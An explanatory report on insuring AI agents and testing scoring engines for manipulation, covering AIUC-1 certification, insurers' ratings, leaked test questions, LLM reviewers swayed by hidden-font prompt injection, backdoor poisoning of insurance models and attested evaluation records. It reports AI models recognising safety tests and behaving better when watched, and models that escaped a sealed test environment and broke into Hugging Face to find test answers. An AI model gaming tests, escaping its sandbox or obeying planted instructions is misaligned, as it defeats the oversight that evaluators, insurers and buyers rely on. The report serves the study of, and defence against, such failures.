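Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that AIUC planned from its launch in July 2025 to offer a standard, audits and insurance together, with prices that reflect how safe an agent is. AIUC issues the certificates for its standard, AIUC-1. It also runs the technical tests, which include simulated attacks, and repeats them every quarter. An outside auditor collects other evidence, and Schellman (2026) announced that it was the first firm authorised to do this.

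In February 2026 the voice-agent company ElevenLabs became the first to obtain a policy based on the certificate. It went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). Armilla, which sells cover of up to $25 million, has evaluated more than 500 AI systems.

The number of tests limits what a test result can show, even if it is reported honestly. If an agent passes all n independent tests, its true failure rate on attacks of that kind could be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. That is 0.06 percent, or about 1 in 1,700, for 5,000 tests, and 3 percent for 100 tests. A busy agent could fail many times at either rate, though ordinary customers are much less likely to cause a failure than a tester trying to break the system.

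AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser points this out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* and advises buyers to find out which agent and model versions the audit covered. A supplier could certify a cautious agent that answers questions and sell another that issues refunds. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because the supplier might add the refund function after the audit.

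The agent can also change without any action by its supplier, because most agents run on another company's model. In 2025, OpenAI made one of its models more flattering, then reversed the change a week later. A quarterly test could easily miss a change that brief, and a lasting change made just after a test could go untested for about three months.

Buyers who rely on an AIUC-1 certificate also need to know whether it covers the version they will receive, because there may be no insurer to check later. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to accounting firms, presents its certificate as evidence that its agents meet the standards of customers' security, legal and procurement teams, but does not mention an insurance policy in the announcement.

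**Live data.** Cowbell, a cyber insurer, argues that testing a model alone is like predicting a driver's accidents from the engine's blueprint. Two companies can use the same model, one to draft text that an employee checks and the other to make payments. In July 2026 Cowbell added three AI factors to the eight in its cyber risk rating:

- **AI Exposure** covers whether a company knows which AI systems it runs, what they can decide and whether people can reverse their decisions.
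- **AI Vulnerability** covers how reliably the systems work, including how often they invent facts and how well they resist prompt injection.
- **AI Assurance** covers documents, access controls, test records and other evidence of good management.

Software connectors collect data from a company's AI systems and keep the rating up to date, so the insurer sees the version of the agent that the company's own customers use. But the insurer sees only the systems that the company connects. The company could leave out its riskiest agent, or not know that a department had started using an agent.

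Trout and colleagues suggest also getting usage data from the model's provider. An insurer could compare the provider's figures with the customer's and ask about any large gap. This would make it harder for the customer to hide an agent, but not impossible, since many developers keep a second provider in reserve.

Companies can more easily prepare the documents behind the third factor just to improve their score. A company can write an excellent policy on human oversight without anyone following it, much as defence contractors gave themselves credit for security controls they didn't have. AIUC-1 has a similar weakness, because documents alone can satisfy some of its controls on safety and society, according to Zeltser. Logs of how often employees overruled an agent would be better evidence.

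Insurers and customers may also prefer not to share such data. Customers fear that an insurer will use it against them in a dispute over a claim. Joerg Proeve, an insurance consultant who used to work at a cyber insurance firm, adds in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that an insurer may face a negligence claim if it finds a weakness and does nothing about it.

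Klaimee, a two-person start-up founded in 2026, first scans public information about an AI agent. It then asks 30 questions about how the agent's company manages it and sends the agent more than 100 test attacks. The whole process takes no more than 24 hours, according to *Klaimee*, a profile by the start-up's backer, Y Combinator.

The scan is the weakest of the three steps. Scans for security ratings can detect an outdated server from outside, but Proeve notes that no scan can show how much money an agent may spend or who must approve its decisions. The remaining public information is largely what the supplier chooses to publish, along with reviews and news that a rival or an admirer could distort. The questions and the test attacks have to make up for this, but the supplier answers the questions itself.

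Testudo bases its underwriting on court cases about AI. It launched its product in January 2026 with MIT and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. By its count, the cumulative number of US lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025.

An applicant can do much less to manipulate these records than to prepare for a test. A company could keep complaints out of the data by settling them before anyone sues, but it can't remove other companies' cases. Lawsuits do little to distinguish between two applicants that nobody has sued. They also arrive late, often long after the agent that caused the harm has changed. Proeve considers Testudo's dataset still thin.

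### Munich Re's performance warranty

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold a different product since 2018. It agrees with the customer on a target for an AI system, such as an accuracy rate, and pays if measured performance falls below it. The customer doesn't have to prove negligence or wait for a lawsuit. Munich Re covers a mortgage-screening tool, for example, after evaluating the tool itself.

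This avoids having to predict lawsuits from a rating, but the insurer still needs an accurate measurement of the tool's performance. Suppose a tool scores 95 percent in the insurer's evaluation and the policy pays out when accuracy is below 93 percent. The insurer thinks it has a margin of two percentage points, but if the tool's accuracy in real use is 92 percent, the policy would pay out from the first day.

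A customer who inflated the first test would get both a better price and an easier payout. After that test, the customer would benefit from a poor measurement instead. The contract has to specify who measures performance and on which cases, because an AI system's error rate depends on the questions and on who judges the answers. Proeve contrasts this with insurance that pays according to readings from an official weather station, which neither side can influence.

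### Leaked questions and test recognition

If a supplier learns the test questions in advance, it can prepare the agent for those questions alone. Suppose a test contains 1,000 attacks and an agent fails 10 percent of them. The supplier obtains 300 of the attacks and blocks their exact wording. The agent now fails about 70 times, or 7 percent, and passes a test that allows a failure rate of up to 8 percent. An attacker who uses slightly different words still succeeds about one time in ten.

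AIUC models its scenarios on documented failures, so a supplier can legitimately prepare by studying those failures and fixing their causes, which makes its agent safer. A supplier that blocks only the known wording is tuning its agent to the test, but it may get the same score.

Tests can leak even when the supplier is honest, because developers train models on huge amounts of text that may include published tests. Gallagher Re argued in June 2026 that tests increasingly shape the models they are supposed to measure, which can inflate published scores. It also warned of models becoming more alike as developers pursue the same scores, since similar models may fail together.

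In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its models in a sealed environment, with their safety restrictions switched off. The models found an unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the test answers. CSIS describes the case as part of a pattern, and reports that the UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. None of these tests was for an insurance rating, and an ordinary customer-service agent has different abilities and a different task. But these tests show that keeping the questions secret from the supplier may not be enough to prevent cheating.

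In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and outside researchers reported that leading models could sometimes distinguish a safety test from ordinary use, and that some behaved better when they recognised a test. If an agent recognised half of the attacks as tests and resisted all of those, testing would show a failure rate of 5 percent instead of the true 10 percent, and the supplier might not know. More frequent testing wouldn't help if every test were equally recognisable, so data from real use is especially valuable.

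### Gallagher Re's objection to current tests

Gallagher Re argued that current methods of evaluating AI models are unfit for underwriting because nobody designed them for that purpose. In *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026), Ed Pocock, the firm's head of cyber security, explained that standard tests show what a model can do under controlled conditions, but insurers want to know how it fails, how often, and whether many customers' systems could fail at once.

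Restricted access to models makes the problem worse. Anthropic initially released its Mythos model only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding software flaws. Pocock said that insurers can't meaningfully price the risk of a model that no independent party can evaluate. They would either add a margin for uncertainty, which raises prices for everyone, or treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety.

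The objection applies most strongly to standard benchmarks, which give every model the same tasks. Trout and colleagues also consider these too blunt for pricing a particular system's risk. They recommend testing each agent on the work it will do and attacking it to find out how serious a failure could be. Such tests show how an agent fails and, to some extent, how often, which Pocock asks about. They reveal much less about correlated failures, because testing one customer's agent doesn't show how many other customers depend on the same model.

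Nobody has publicly shown that a better AI-risk rating is associated with fewer or smaller claims. Proeve says he has seen no public demonstration of how to get from a test result to the frequency and cost of losses and the risk of a whole portfolio. Gallagher Re also has an interest in the debate, as Testudo's partner, but the conclusion that this evidence is missing doesn't rely on Gallagher Re's statements.

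Trout and colleagues answer that insurers have previously priced a new technology with little data. They say that nuclear insurers' estimates were remarkably accurate by the 1970s, partly because engineers inspected the plants. The precedent is encouraging, but an insurer can visit about a hundred reactors more easily than it can inspect thousands of AI agents that change every few months.

### Insurers that rate what they insure

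AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites the critic Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. He gives the precedent of the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the customers they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The supplier also chooses its AIUC-1 auditor, so it could look for a lenient one, as a defence contractor could.

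AIUC's founders reply that a false rating would cost them money through losses on the agents they had certified. Trout and colleagues argue that the same is true of insurers in general, because an insurer pays claims when it is wrong, while a firm that only sells audits loses some reputation.

This reply is stronger when the rater bears more of each loss. Suppose a rating firm earns $40,000 from certifying an agent, and passing a bad one adds $100,000 to expected claims. By passing the bad agent, the firm loses $60,000 if it pays all of those claims, gains $30,000 if it pays a tenth, and breaks even if it pays 40 percent. Proeve reports that the established insurer Beazley issues the policies that AIUC sells, so Beazley owes the claims. AIUC might share those losses by contract, and it could lose the partnership after a run of bad losses, but its incentive to reject bad agents is probably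 weaker than the founders' argument suggests.

The reply also applies only to agents that AIUC insures. A supplier can show a buyer its certificate without having a policy, in which case no insurer loses money if the certificate is wrong.

Cyber insurance gives mixed evidence on whether having money at stake makes insurers careful. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while their security requirements stayed shallow. Trout and colleagues point out that the best-performing 25% of large cyber insurers consistently paid out a much smaller share of their premiums than the market as a whole, which they attribute partly to better selection and advice. However, they chose this group by its results, and some insurers would do well by luck in any year.

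Proeve wants an independent body to rate insurers' customers, as credit rating agencies rate borrowers for lenders. This would separate rating from selling insurance, but Korman's objection to AIUC would still apply if the rated companies paid the body's fees.

### Licensed verifiers and access to the labs

CSIS proposes that governments license independent verifiers to test AI systems against published standards. The idea comes from the nonprofit Fathom, which funded the CSIS report. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that allows a pilot with up to five licensed verifiers from July 2027. Taking part is voluntary, but a company with a verified system could use the result as evidence in a lawsuit. A bill in Ohio would go further by presuming that the company isn't liable, unless it misled the verifier or hid a serious risk. The bill was still in committee in August.

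The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, and could shop around for a lenient one, as bond issuers did. CSIS replies that the verifiers would need a public licence, that their staff couldn't own shares in the companies they check, and that an insurer relying on their work would still risk its own money.

Licensing is the stronger part of this response because a state can withdraw a licence. Banning verifiers from owning shares doesn't remove their incentive to keep a paying customer. A regulator could weaken that incentive by assigning verifiers to companies or by having the insurer choose them. Ohio's penalty for misleading a verifier would directly discourage a supplier from submitting a specially prepared version of its system, though someone would have to discover that it differed from the normal version.

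Verifiers also need enough access to do their work. Some AI labs gave outside evaluators more access in late 2026, which partly addresses Gallagher Re's complaint about restricted models. This doesn't give an insurer access to a customer's own agent, with its particular tools, data and spending limits.

### The missing case

CSIS and Proeve both survey this market, but neither describes a case in which a manipulated AI-risk rating changed an insurance policy or a purchase. The ways to mislead a rating described above are therefore mostly inferred from how the ratings work. The lack of a case is weak evidence that the ratings are hard to manipulate, because there have been few opportunities to find out. Proeve calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial" and says claims are still sparse. The ElevenLabs policy, the first based on an AIUC-1 certificate, is only ten months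 old.

After a large claim, an insurer would have reason to compare the agent it tested with the one that caused the loss, as Travelers did when it compared a customer's answers about security with the customer's actual security after a ransomware attack. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers require records of software versions and of each agent's actions. Without these records, an insurer that suspected the customer had switched agents would have little evidence besides the customer's account.

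## How scoring engines are tested for manipulation

Finding a manipulable score before an engine goes into use is cheaper than finding it after a large claim, but developers have traditionally tested only for accuracy on past cases. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026), for example, tests an underwriting system for small and medium-sized businesses by comparing its results on 500 cases with experts' answers. "Adversarial" refers to the system's critique of its own work, which makes the system about 33 percent slower. The test included no applicants trying to get a cheaper policy, and the researchers didn't track later losses on the policies.

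Early work on manipulation in insurance mostly relied on single examples. Luciano and colleagues describe one from health insurance, where a small change to an X-ray image made a model classify a benign growth as malignant, so that the patient could claim more. In *The New Frontier*, Schneider and Szpruch now recommend combining attacks, stress tests and continuous monitoring with tests based on the system's real work. They also recommend statistical checks for bias and consistency wherever a language model acts as the judge.

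*FraudBench* (2026), a study of financial risk models, measures how conclusions about a model's robustness change with the attack test protocol. A claim that an engine is "robust" therefore means little unless the tester reports what the simulated attackers could change, know and spend. Scoring engines have no standard test procedure, but published methods and past incidents suggest a workable order of steps.

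### What each input costs to change

The tester first lists every input, who controls it and what a false or tuned value would cost. For an invented car insurer, the list might begin like this:

| Input | Who controls it | Cost of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual mileage | The applicant | Nothing |
| Address where the car is kept | The applicant | Nothing, unless the insurer asks for proof |
| Other drivers in the household | The applicant | Nothing, unless the insurer checks |
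| Share of credit in use | The applicant, through the credit bureau | Enough cash to pay down a card for a month |
| Past claims | Other insurers, through their records | High |

Input changes that cost nothing to make deserve the most attention. Verisk, which sells data to insurers, reports in *Garaging errors a significant cause of premium leakage* that more than 10 percent of car policies in one study had a verifiable error in the address where the car is kept. Some of the addresses belonged to prisons and check-cashing shops. Other errors were probably honest mistakes, since students go away to college and some people move with the seasons.

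Kireev and colleagues point out that the tester needs only a lower bound on what each change costs an applicant, because an engine that withstands attackers who can change their data cheaply also withstands those who have to pay more. The cost of changing several fields has to be the sum of the individual costs, and raising a value may cost more than lowering it.

They also suggest subtracting the expected cost of getting caught from the applicant's gain. In the earlier example, a false field was worth $704 to an applicant with a 1 in 31 chance of a $50,000 loss. If the insurer discovers the lie in a third of such claims and refuses to pay, the applicant loses about $538 in expected cover, and the lie is worth only $166. If it discovers the lie in half of them, the applicant is better off telling the truth.

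### The direction and size of each change

The tester then changes one input at a time and checks that the score moves in the right direction. Even a respectable model can fail this test. *Can a small additional claim lower the premium?* (2026) analyses an insurance pricing model in which a customer may have an incentive to file an additional claim if it is very small.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A model calculates a customer's expected annual cost by multiplying the predicted number of claims per year by their predicted average size. After one claim of $10,000, it predicts 0.10 claims of $6,000 each, for an expected cost of $600. The customer then files a second claim for $50. The predicted number of claims rises to 0.12, but the small claim lowers the predicted size to $4,500, so the expected cost falls to $540.

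The same study found that a condition can guarantee the right order for the basic premium but not for a policy with a deductible, so an insurer needs to repeat the check for each product.

A developer can also design the model so that worse answers never lower the risk score. The questionnaire in *AI in Insurance* (2026) starts each applicant at zero risk and adds points for worse answers, with extra points for some combinations, so no answer can reduce the total. The researchers chose this rule because it is easy to analyse, and they accept that a trained model can be more accurate.

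Under a rule like this, a worse answer never raises the score, but an applicant can still raise it by falsely giving a better one. The tester therefore also records the largest change in score that each unverified answer can cause. The 11-point step in the earlier credit scorecard, for example, would improve the apparent odds by about two thirds on a scale where 15 points double them. Narrower bands with smaller steps would reduce the gain from a false answer that moves the applicant up one band.

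### Searching for cheap ways across the cut-off

Checking one field at a time can miss combinations, so the tester next uses software to search for sets of changes that move the score across the cut-off within an attack budget. The search also has to update any fields that depend on the ones it changes, so that the altered application is still possible.

*TabularBench* (2024), a public benchmark for tabular models, builds such constraints into its tests. It also allows for features that a system calculates internally and that an attacker may not know about. Its attacks use the method from *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), which combines a search with steps that follow the model's gradient.

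In *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*, Pang and Li (2025) got 99 percent of their altered fraudulent claims past a detector without knowing its training data or how it worked. To interpret that success rate, an insurer would also need to know how difficult or expensive each alteration would be for a real claimant, and whether a doctor or hospital would have to cooperate.

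Kireev and colleagues report attack success by budget. On their card-payment data, the attack's average success rate across three kinds of model was 45 percent with a budget of $10, 57 percent with $30 and 68 percent with no limit. Most of the attack's success was therefore possible with only $10, which a single test with an unlimited budget would not have revealed. They counted only cases that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so its ordinary mistakes didn't inflate the result.

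One quick way to search for attacks takes the best-looking change at each step, so it can miss a cheaper attack. When it was compared with a slower search that always finds the cheapest attack, the median attack it found cost no more than necessary, but the average attack cost 1.8 times the minimum, and a few cost over 100 times the minimum. A tester who used only the quick search could therefore conclude that an application is safe from an attacker with $100 to spend when a $1 change would be enough. Running the slower search on a sample of applications would show how often this happens.

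After adding a defence, the tester has to attack again with methods designed to get around it, because a defence trained on one attack may fail against another. NIST makes the same point about AI security in general. Real attackers keep looking for new methods and adapt them to particular targets and defences, so a fixed evaluation gradually becomes less useful.

### What 46 flipped applications could cost

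An invented test shows how to turn search results into money. The tester draws 2,000 past applications at random and finds 46 that would change from refusal to acceptance with $100 or less of false or tuned data. The share is

46 / 2,000 = 2.3 percent

and the 95 percent interval is

2.3% ± 1.96 × √(0.023 × 0.977 / 2,000) ≈ 1.6% to 3.0%

At $704 of underpricing each, a book of 100,000 policies could lose

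100,000 × 0.023 × $704 ≈ $1.6 million

if everyone who could cheat did. The interval for the share gives a range of about $1.2 million to $2.1 million, but this covers only the luck of the sample. Other errors are probably larger.

Most people who could cheat won't. If one in ten did, the loss would be about $160,000. The $704 figure also comes from a single applicant, and the underpricing would be larger or smaller for others.

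The estimate could also be too low for several reasons. Someone who gains $704 may be willing to spend more than $100, and a larger budget would flip more applications. The test counts only people who cross from refusal to acceptance, so it misses accepted customers who lie to get a lower price. The calculation also applies the 2.3 percent flip rate to policies, although it is a share of applications. An insurer that accepts 60 percent of applicants needs about 167,000 applications to fill a book of 100,000 policies, which would mean about 3,800 flips instead of 2,300.

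Industry estimates suggest the omissions can matter a lot. Claims Journal's *Misinformation Leads to Auto Premium Leakage of $29B Per Year* (2017) reports Verisk's estimate that omitted or misstated information cost US car insurers at least $29 billion in 2016, or 14 percent of premiums. With an average premium of $1,000, a 14 percent loss would be $140 per policy, almost nine times the $16 per policy from the invented loss of $1.6 million.

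Drivers missing from the policy were the largest source of lost premium in Verisk's estimate. Its article *Mispriced driver risk a leading source of premium leakage* estimates that as many as 12 percent of standard policies may have an unlisted driver, and that adding a newly licensed teenager can cost $2,000 or more a year. Verisk sells insurers ways to find such errors, and its total includes honest mistakes as well as cheating. Still, the estimate suggests that a test limited to applicants near a cut-off could miss most of the lost premium.

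One way to handle many uncertain assumptions is to vary them all at once. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) does this for a method of pricing insurance on AI agents. The researchers had 1,000 records of agents at work but no real claims, so they assigned the losses themselves. They then randomly changed the size of the losses, the cost of intervening and other assumptions 500 times, recalculating the results each time. The paper calls this a sensitivity analysis and not a certificate, which is accurate because recalculation cannot replace data on real claims.

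### Paired documents for language models

Testing a language model requires a different kind of search, because an applicant can add any text to a document. Testers usually make two copies of each document that differ only in the planted text, and have the same model score both.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested 12 models on 898 scientific papers. They planted an instruction in an altered font, so that a person sees a harmless notice but software that extracts the text gets the instruction. They then counted how many papers scoring below 8 out of 10 rose to at least 8. The first two columns of figures come from their results for papers from the NeurIPS 2022 conference, and the third is the product of the first two.

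| Model | Papers below 8 without planted text | Share of those raised to 8 or more | Share of all papers raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 94.1% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.7% | 52.8% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.3% | 65.4% | 29% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.3% | 8.0% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.7% | 0.0% | 0% |

Planted text raised a larger share of all papers to a score of at least 8 with GPT-4.1-mini than with GPT-4o-mini, although GPT-4o-mini looks much easier to manipulate in the middle column. GPT-4o-mini had already given most papers at least 8, so there were fewer left to raise. The last column is the relevant one for a buyer who wants to know how many bids could wrongly pass.

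A strict grader can also look more resistant to manipulation than it is. The planted text raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for 10 percent of its low-scoring papers, but none reached 8. The model gave scores of at least 8 much more readily to papers from another conference, and 7.6 percent of the low-scoring papers in that group reached 8 with the planted text. Testers therefore need to use the buyer's cut-off and the kind of document the buyer receives.

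Testing one planted sentence in one position is also not enough. Li and colleagues found that wording made the most difference with Gemini 3 Flash. Planting the text at the end of the paper worked better than planting it at the beginning, and raised 87 percent of low-scoring papers to a score of 8 or more. Repeating the text didn't consistently help.

The tester also needs to score the clean copy several times to learn how much scores change without an attack. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) compared a neutral prompt with text that asked for a good review and text that asked for a bad one. Scores from most models moved in the requested direction, so it is unlikely that added text simply makes a model more generous. DeepSeek-R1 70B and Llama 3.1 70B showed little or no reaction.

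When an engine ranks applicants against each other, Baxi and colleagues recommend testing it with several applicants cheating at once, because the benefit of a trick shrinks as more people use it. They also shuffled the résumés in every round so that a candidate's position couldn't affect the average.

Testers should report how often an attack works as well as its average gain. In one study, a command to GPT-4o-mini moved less experienced candidates up by 2.6 places on average, but it helped in only 46 percent of rounds. If it made no difference in the other rounds, it moved candidates up by an average of nearly six places when it worked.

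Testers can use the same altered documents to test an employer's or buyer's detectors. The font trick uses text of normal size and colour, so rules that flag tiny or pale type would probably miss it. The slower hireEZ detector, which compares the page image with the extracted text, has a better chance of catching it.

### Testing the calculator

Most test cases for an online scoring calculator come from past incidents. The tester tries to reach the calculator without logging in, enters an impossible date of birth, and reads everything the server sends to the browser, including fields that the page hides. The tester then sends back an altered price or risk score, which the server should ignore. The tests should use invented people's details so that a failed test doesn't expose anyone's data.

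Swiss Re's *AI getting hacked* recommends strict access management and suitable usage limits. A limit that protects a decision tree may barely protect a simple scorecard, so the tester can run the extraction attack against the engine from one account and then from 20. Each time, the tester records how closely the copy matches the original and how long the operator takes to notice the attack.

### Bunching above the cut-off

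Once the engine is in use, the operator can look for signs that applicants are manipulating it. One is an unusually high number of scores just above the cut-off and too few just below, which the operator can see only if it keeps the scores of refused applicants. The following figures are invented and use a cut-off of 620.

| Score | Applicants expected from the overall pattern | Actual applicants |
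|---|---|---|
| 610–614 | 415 | 405 |
| 615–619 | 410 | 300 |
| 620–624 | 405 | 520 |
| 625–629 | 400 | 395 |

There are 115 more applicants than expected just above the cut-off. Chance would typically account for a difference of about 20, so the excess probably has another cause.

The operator can also check whether these customers have more losses than their scores predict, but this takes much longer. On the scale used earlier, a score in the low 620s means a chance of loss of about 1.8 percent, so the insurer would expect about 9 losses among the 520 customers. If 115 of them had odds of 30 to 1, it would expect about 11, which it could not distinguish from an ordinary bad year. To detect the difference, the insurer would need a far larger group or many years of claims, whereas the bunching is visible as soon as the applications arrive.

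Bunching just above a cut-off doesn't prove that anyone lied. An agent may have told customers to pay down a card before applying, which is tuning, or some customers may have changed their habits for good. Manipulation can also happen without bunching, because applicants who don't know where the cut-off is won't gather just above it, and someone who buys a much better credit record may score far above it. A sensible response is to ask a random sample of the people just above the cut-off for proof of their answers.

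*Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (2025) offers a way to tell false reports from real changes, based on the observation that only real changes affect what happens later. It applies this method to Medicare, the US health programme for older people, in which private insurers receive more money for patients with certain diagnoses. These insurers record more of those diagnoses than the government-run part of the programme does, and attribute the difference to better care.

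The researchers used patients in the government-run part for comparison, because nobody there gains from adding a diagnosis. They tested two diagnosis groups that raise payments, and their method found high rates of misreporting for both. A simpler method also found high rates for diagnoses that don't raise payments, where there is little reason to cheat. Another method produced negative rates, which are impossible.

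A car insurer could test for manipulation by comparing the mileage that customers report with odometer readings taken after accidents. Customers who really drive less would have lower readings.

### A signed record of each evaluation

Monitoring applicants doesn't reveal whether the operator used the right model or changed the score afterwards. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a design for this problem that addresses six threats. The design is for public agencies that use a language model to help assess grant proposals, but most of it would work for tenders too.

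| Threat | Response |
|---|---|
| An applicant tailors a proposal to the model's habits | Keep the model and rubric secret |
| An applicant hides instructions in the document | Clean the document and log anything suspicious |
| An insider changes the score after the model produces it | Sign the result before it leaves protected hardware |
| The agency runs the wrong model or rubric | Compare what is running with a published record of the approved version |
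| Someone removes or alters part of the proposal before the model reads it | Record both the original and the cleaned copy |
| A cloud operator reads the model or rubric | Encrypt the computer's memory |

When an applicant submits a file, software calculates its hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. The software then makes a cleaned copy that keeps only the readable text and section structure, without comments, hidden layers or invisible characters. It hashes this copy too and lists anything that looked like an attempt to instruct the model.

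The cleaned copy goes to a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. Before the evaluation, the processor measures the software loaded there, including the model, the rubric and the standard instructions. An outside verifier compares this measurement with the approved version. The agency has signed that version and published it as hashes, so the rubric stays secret.

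The model then scores the proposal. Before the result leaves the protected area, the system signs a record that links the original file, the cleaned copy, the model, the rubric, the time and the output. Bicakci calls this record an attested evaluation bundle. It goes into a log that nobody can change without leaving a trace. Human reviewers receive the bundle and the original proposal, and make the final decision.

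An auditor with this record can verify that the approved model and rubric produced the score and that nobody changed the score later. In the Equifax case, an auditor could have seen that a server running test code did not match the approved version, unless someone had approved the faulty code. In a dispute like Salient's, if the agency had used a model, the protester would have had evidence of what it read and produced.

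The record doesn't prove that the score was right. Bicakci says that a biased model or a bad rubric can produce a valid record. A proposal that claims a certificate its author doesn't have can also produce one.

The cleaning step removes text that people can't see, but the font trick shows people one set of words and gives software another. If the cleaning software relies on the stored characters, it could keep the planted text. A filter for suspicious instructions might catch a command but would probably miss an invented qualification. Reading the words from an image of the page would be safer, though image recognition also makes mistakes.

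The cleaning also happens before the proposal reaches the protected hardware. To check that nobody removed a paragraph, an auditor has to clean the original again by the same rules and compare the two hashes.

The defence against tailoring relies on secrecy, which tends to weaken over time. Bicakci expects applicants to learn only from overall funding results, but the design also gives them reports on their scores. Someone who applies every year, or a consultant with many clients, could learn quite a lot from these reports.

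An agency that maintains its own record of approved versions also has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep it. The paper describes a design and doesn't measure its cost or speed. A mathematical proof that the model ran correctly would remove the need to trust the processor's manufacturer, but producing one is still far too slow for large language models.

### Hidden questions, bounties and poisoned training data

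Testers can limit the damage from leaked questions by keeping some secret and replacing others regularly, which also lets them check for leaks. Suppose an AI agent fails 15 of 500 questions that the tester has used for a year, and 50 of 500 new ones of the same kind and difficulty. The gap between 3 and 10 percent is too large to be chance, so the agent or its developer has probably seen the old questions. The tester should then use only the 10 percent figure. Replacing a quarter of the questions every three months would renew the whole set in a year.

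Outsiders can find weaknesses that the test's designers didn't think of. In the red-teaming competitions that NIST describes, people try to break real models and defences. A company can get similar testing all year round through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws. An insurer could offer one on a copy of its engine and pay for any realistic false application that crosses the cut-off more cheaply than the known ones. A bounty doesn't measure how common a weakness is, so it can supplement the search on a random sample but not replace it.

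NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is useful for finding gaps in a test plan. It classifies attacks by the attacker's aim and knowledge, and by whether they happen while a model is being trained or after it goes into use. A plan that includes only false applications would omit data theft and attempts to slow the service. Luciano and colleagues note that an attack can slow underwriting and annoy customers even if no price changes.

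Such a plan would also leave out attacks on the training data. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds records with a particular pattern to this data so that the model later gives the wrong answer whenever the pattern appears. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (Kühlem, Otten and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from the German insurer Debeka and the University of Koblenz, tested such attacks on four models trained on two insurance datasets to predict claims or detect fraud.

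A conference abstract published by ENBIS, a European network of statisticians, seems to describe the same project. It also covers label-flipping, in which an attacker changes recorded outcomes in the training data, for example from "fraud" to "honest". The researchers considered this a minor threat because it is hard to do and gains the attacker little, but even a small share of false labels could make a model less accurate. An applicant could rarely alter an insurer's training data, so the threat comes mainly from insiders and data suppliers.

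### Published tests of real engines

There seems to be no published test in which an insurer or public buyer searched for manipulations of an engine it was using, within a budget, and reported how many decisions changed. The Debeka study comes closest among insurers, but it used models trained for research. The tests on home loans, Lending Club loans and medical claims also used research models.

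The few published checks of live systems each cover only one step. For example, Ikar created false signals for EPSS, and Demirkapi queried Experian's interface. In procurement, neither Georgia's account of its tool nor the Ohio study reports a test for manipulation.

Private tests are probably more common. InsureReinsure's *Red teaming is an effective tool for insurer assessment of AI risks* (2025), a legal commentary, says that insurers attack both their own AI systems and those they buy, and that some vendors disclose doing the same. Companies have good reasons to keep the details private, since a list of successful manipulations would help future applicants manipulate their scores. But they could publish the budget, the number of applications tested and the share that crossed the cut-off without revealing the methods used.

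## What regulators require of scoring engines, 2023 to 2026

Insurers and public buyers publish almost nothing about how well their engines withstand manipulation, and as of December 2026 few rules require them to test this. Most rules deal with accuracy, fairness and documentation, and an engine can do well on all three and still be easy to manipulate. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a test against deliberate manipulation, but it covers only some kinds of insurance, and the relevant duties don't apply until December 2027.

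### The US model bulletin

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) approved a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. The bulletin takes effect only where a state adopts it, because states regulate insurance in the US. NAIC (2026) lists 24 states and the District of Columbia as having adopted it by 1 May 2026. California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own rules or guidance.

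In its bulletin, NAIC (2023) expects insurers to have a written programme for managing their AI systems from design to retirement. Insurers' decisions must not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory", a standard that comes from existing law and applies whatever tools they use. The bulletin only "encourages" tests "to identify errors and bias".

Two other items relate more closely to manipulation. The programme should assess robustness, a term the bulletin doesn't define, and protect against "unauthorized access to the Predictive Models themselves". That wording covers an intruder who copies a model from the insurer's server, but perhaps not model extraction through a public quote page.

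An insurer can validate a model by comparing its performance before and after launch, or its answers with those of experts. Neither comparison is likely to reveal a modest amount of cheating. In the invented test described earlier, if one in ten of the applicants who could cheat did so, about 0.2 percent of decisions would change, which would hardly affect the model's average accuracy.

The bulletin is mainly meant to protect customers from insurers. Its central term is "Adverse Consumer Outcome", a decision that hurts a consumer and breaks insurance law. The term doesn't cover a decision to give a lying applicant a cheap policy, because that decision helps the applicant. Honest customers may pay more because of the lie, but it would be hard to identify a particular decision that wronged them.

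Regulators have another basis for action, because the rating laws cited in the bulletin also forbid "inadequate" rates. If an insurer undercharges enough people who lie, its rates could be too low to cover its claims. This would probably become apparent only after the losses occurred.

### What examiners ask

NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* gives state examiners four optional sets of questions about how many AI systems an insurer uses, how it governs them, how its high-risk models work and what data goes into them. Twelve states began piloting it in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*.

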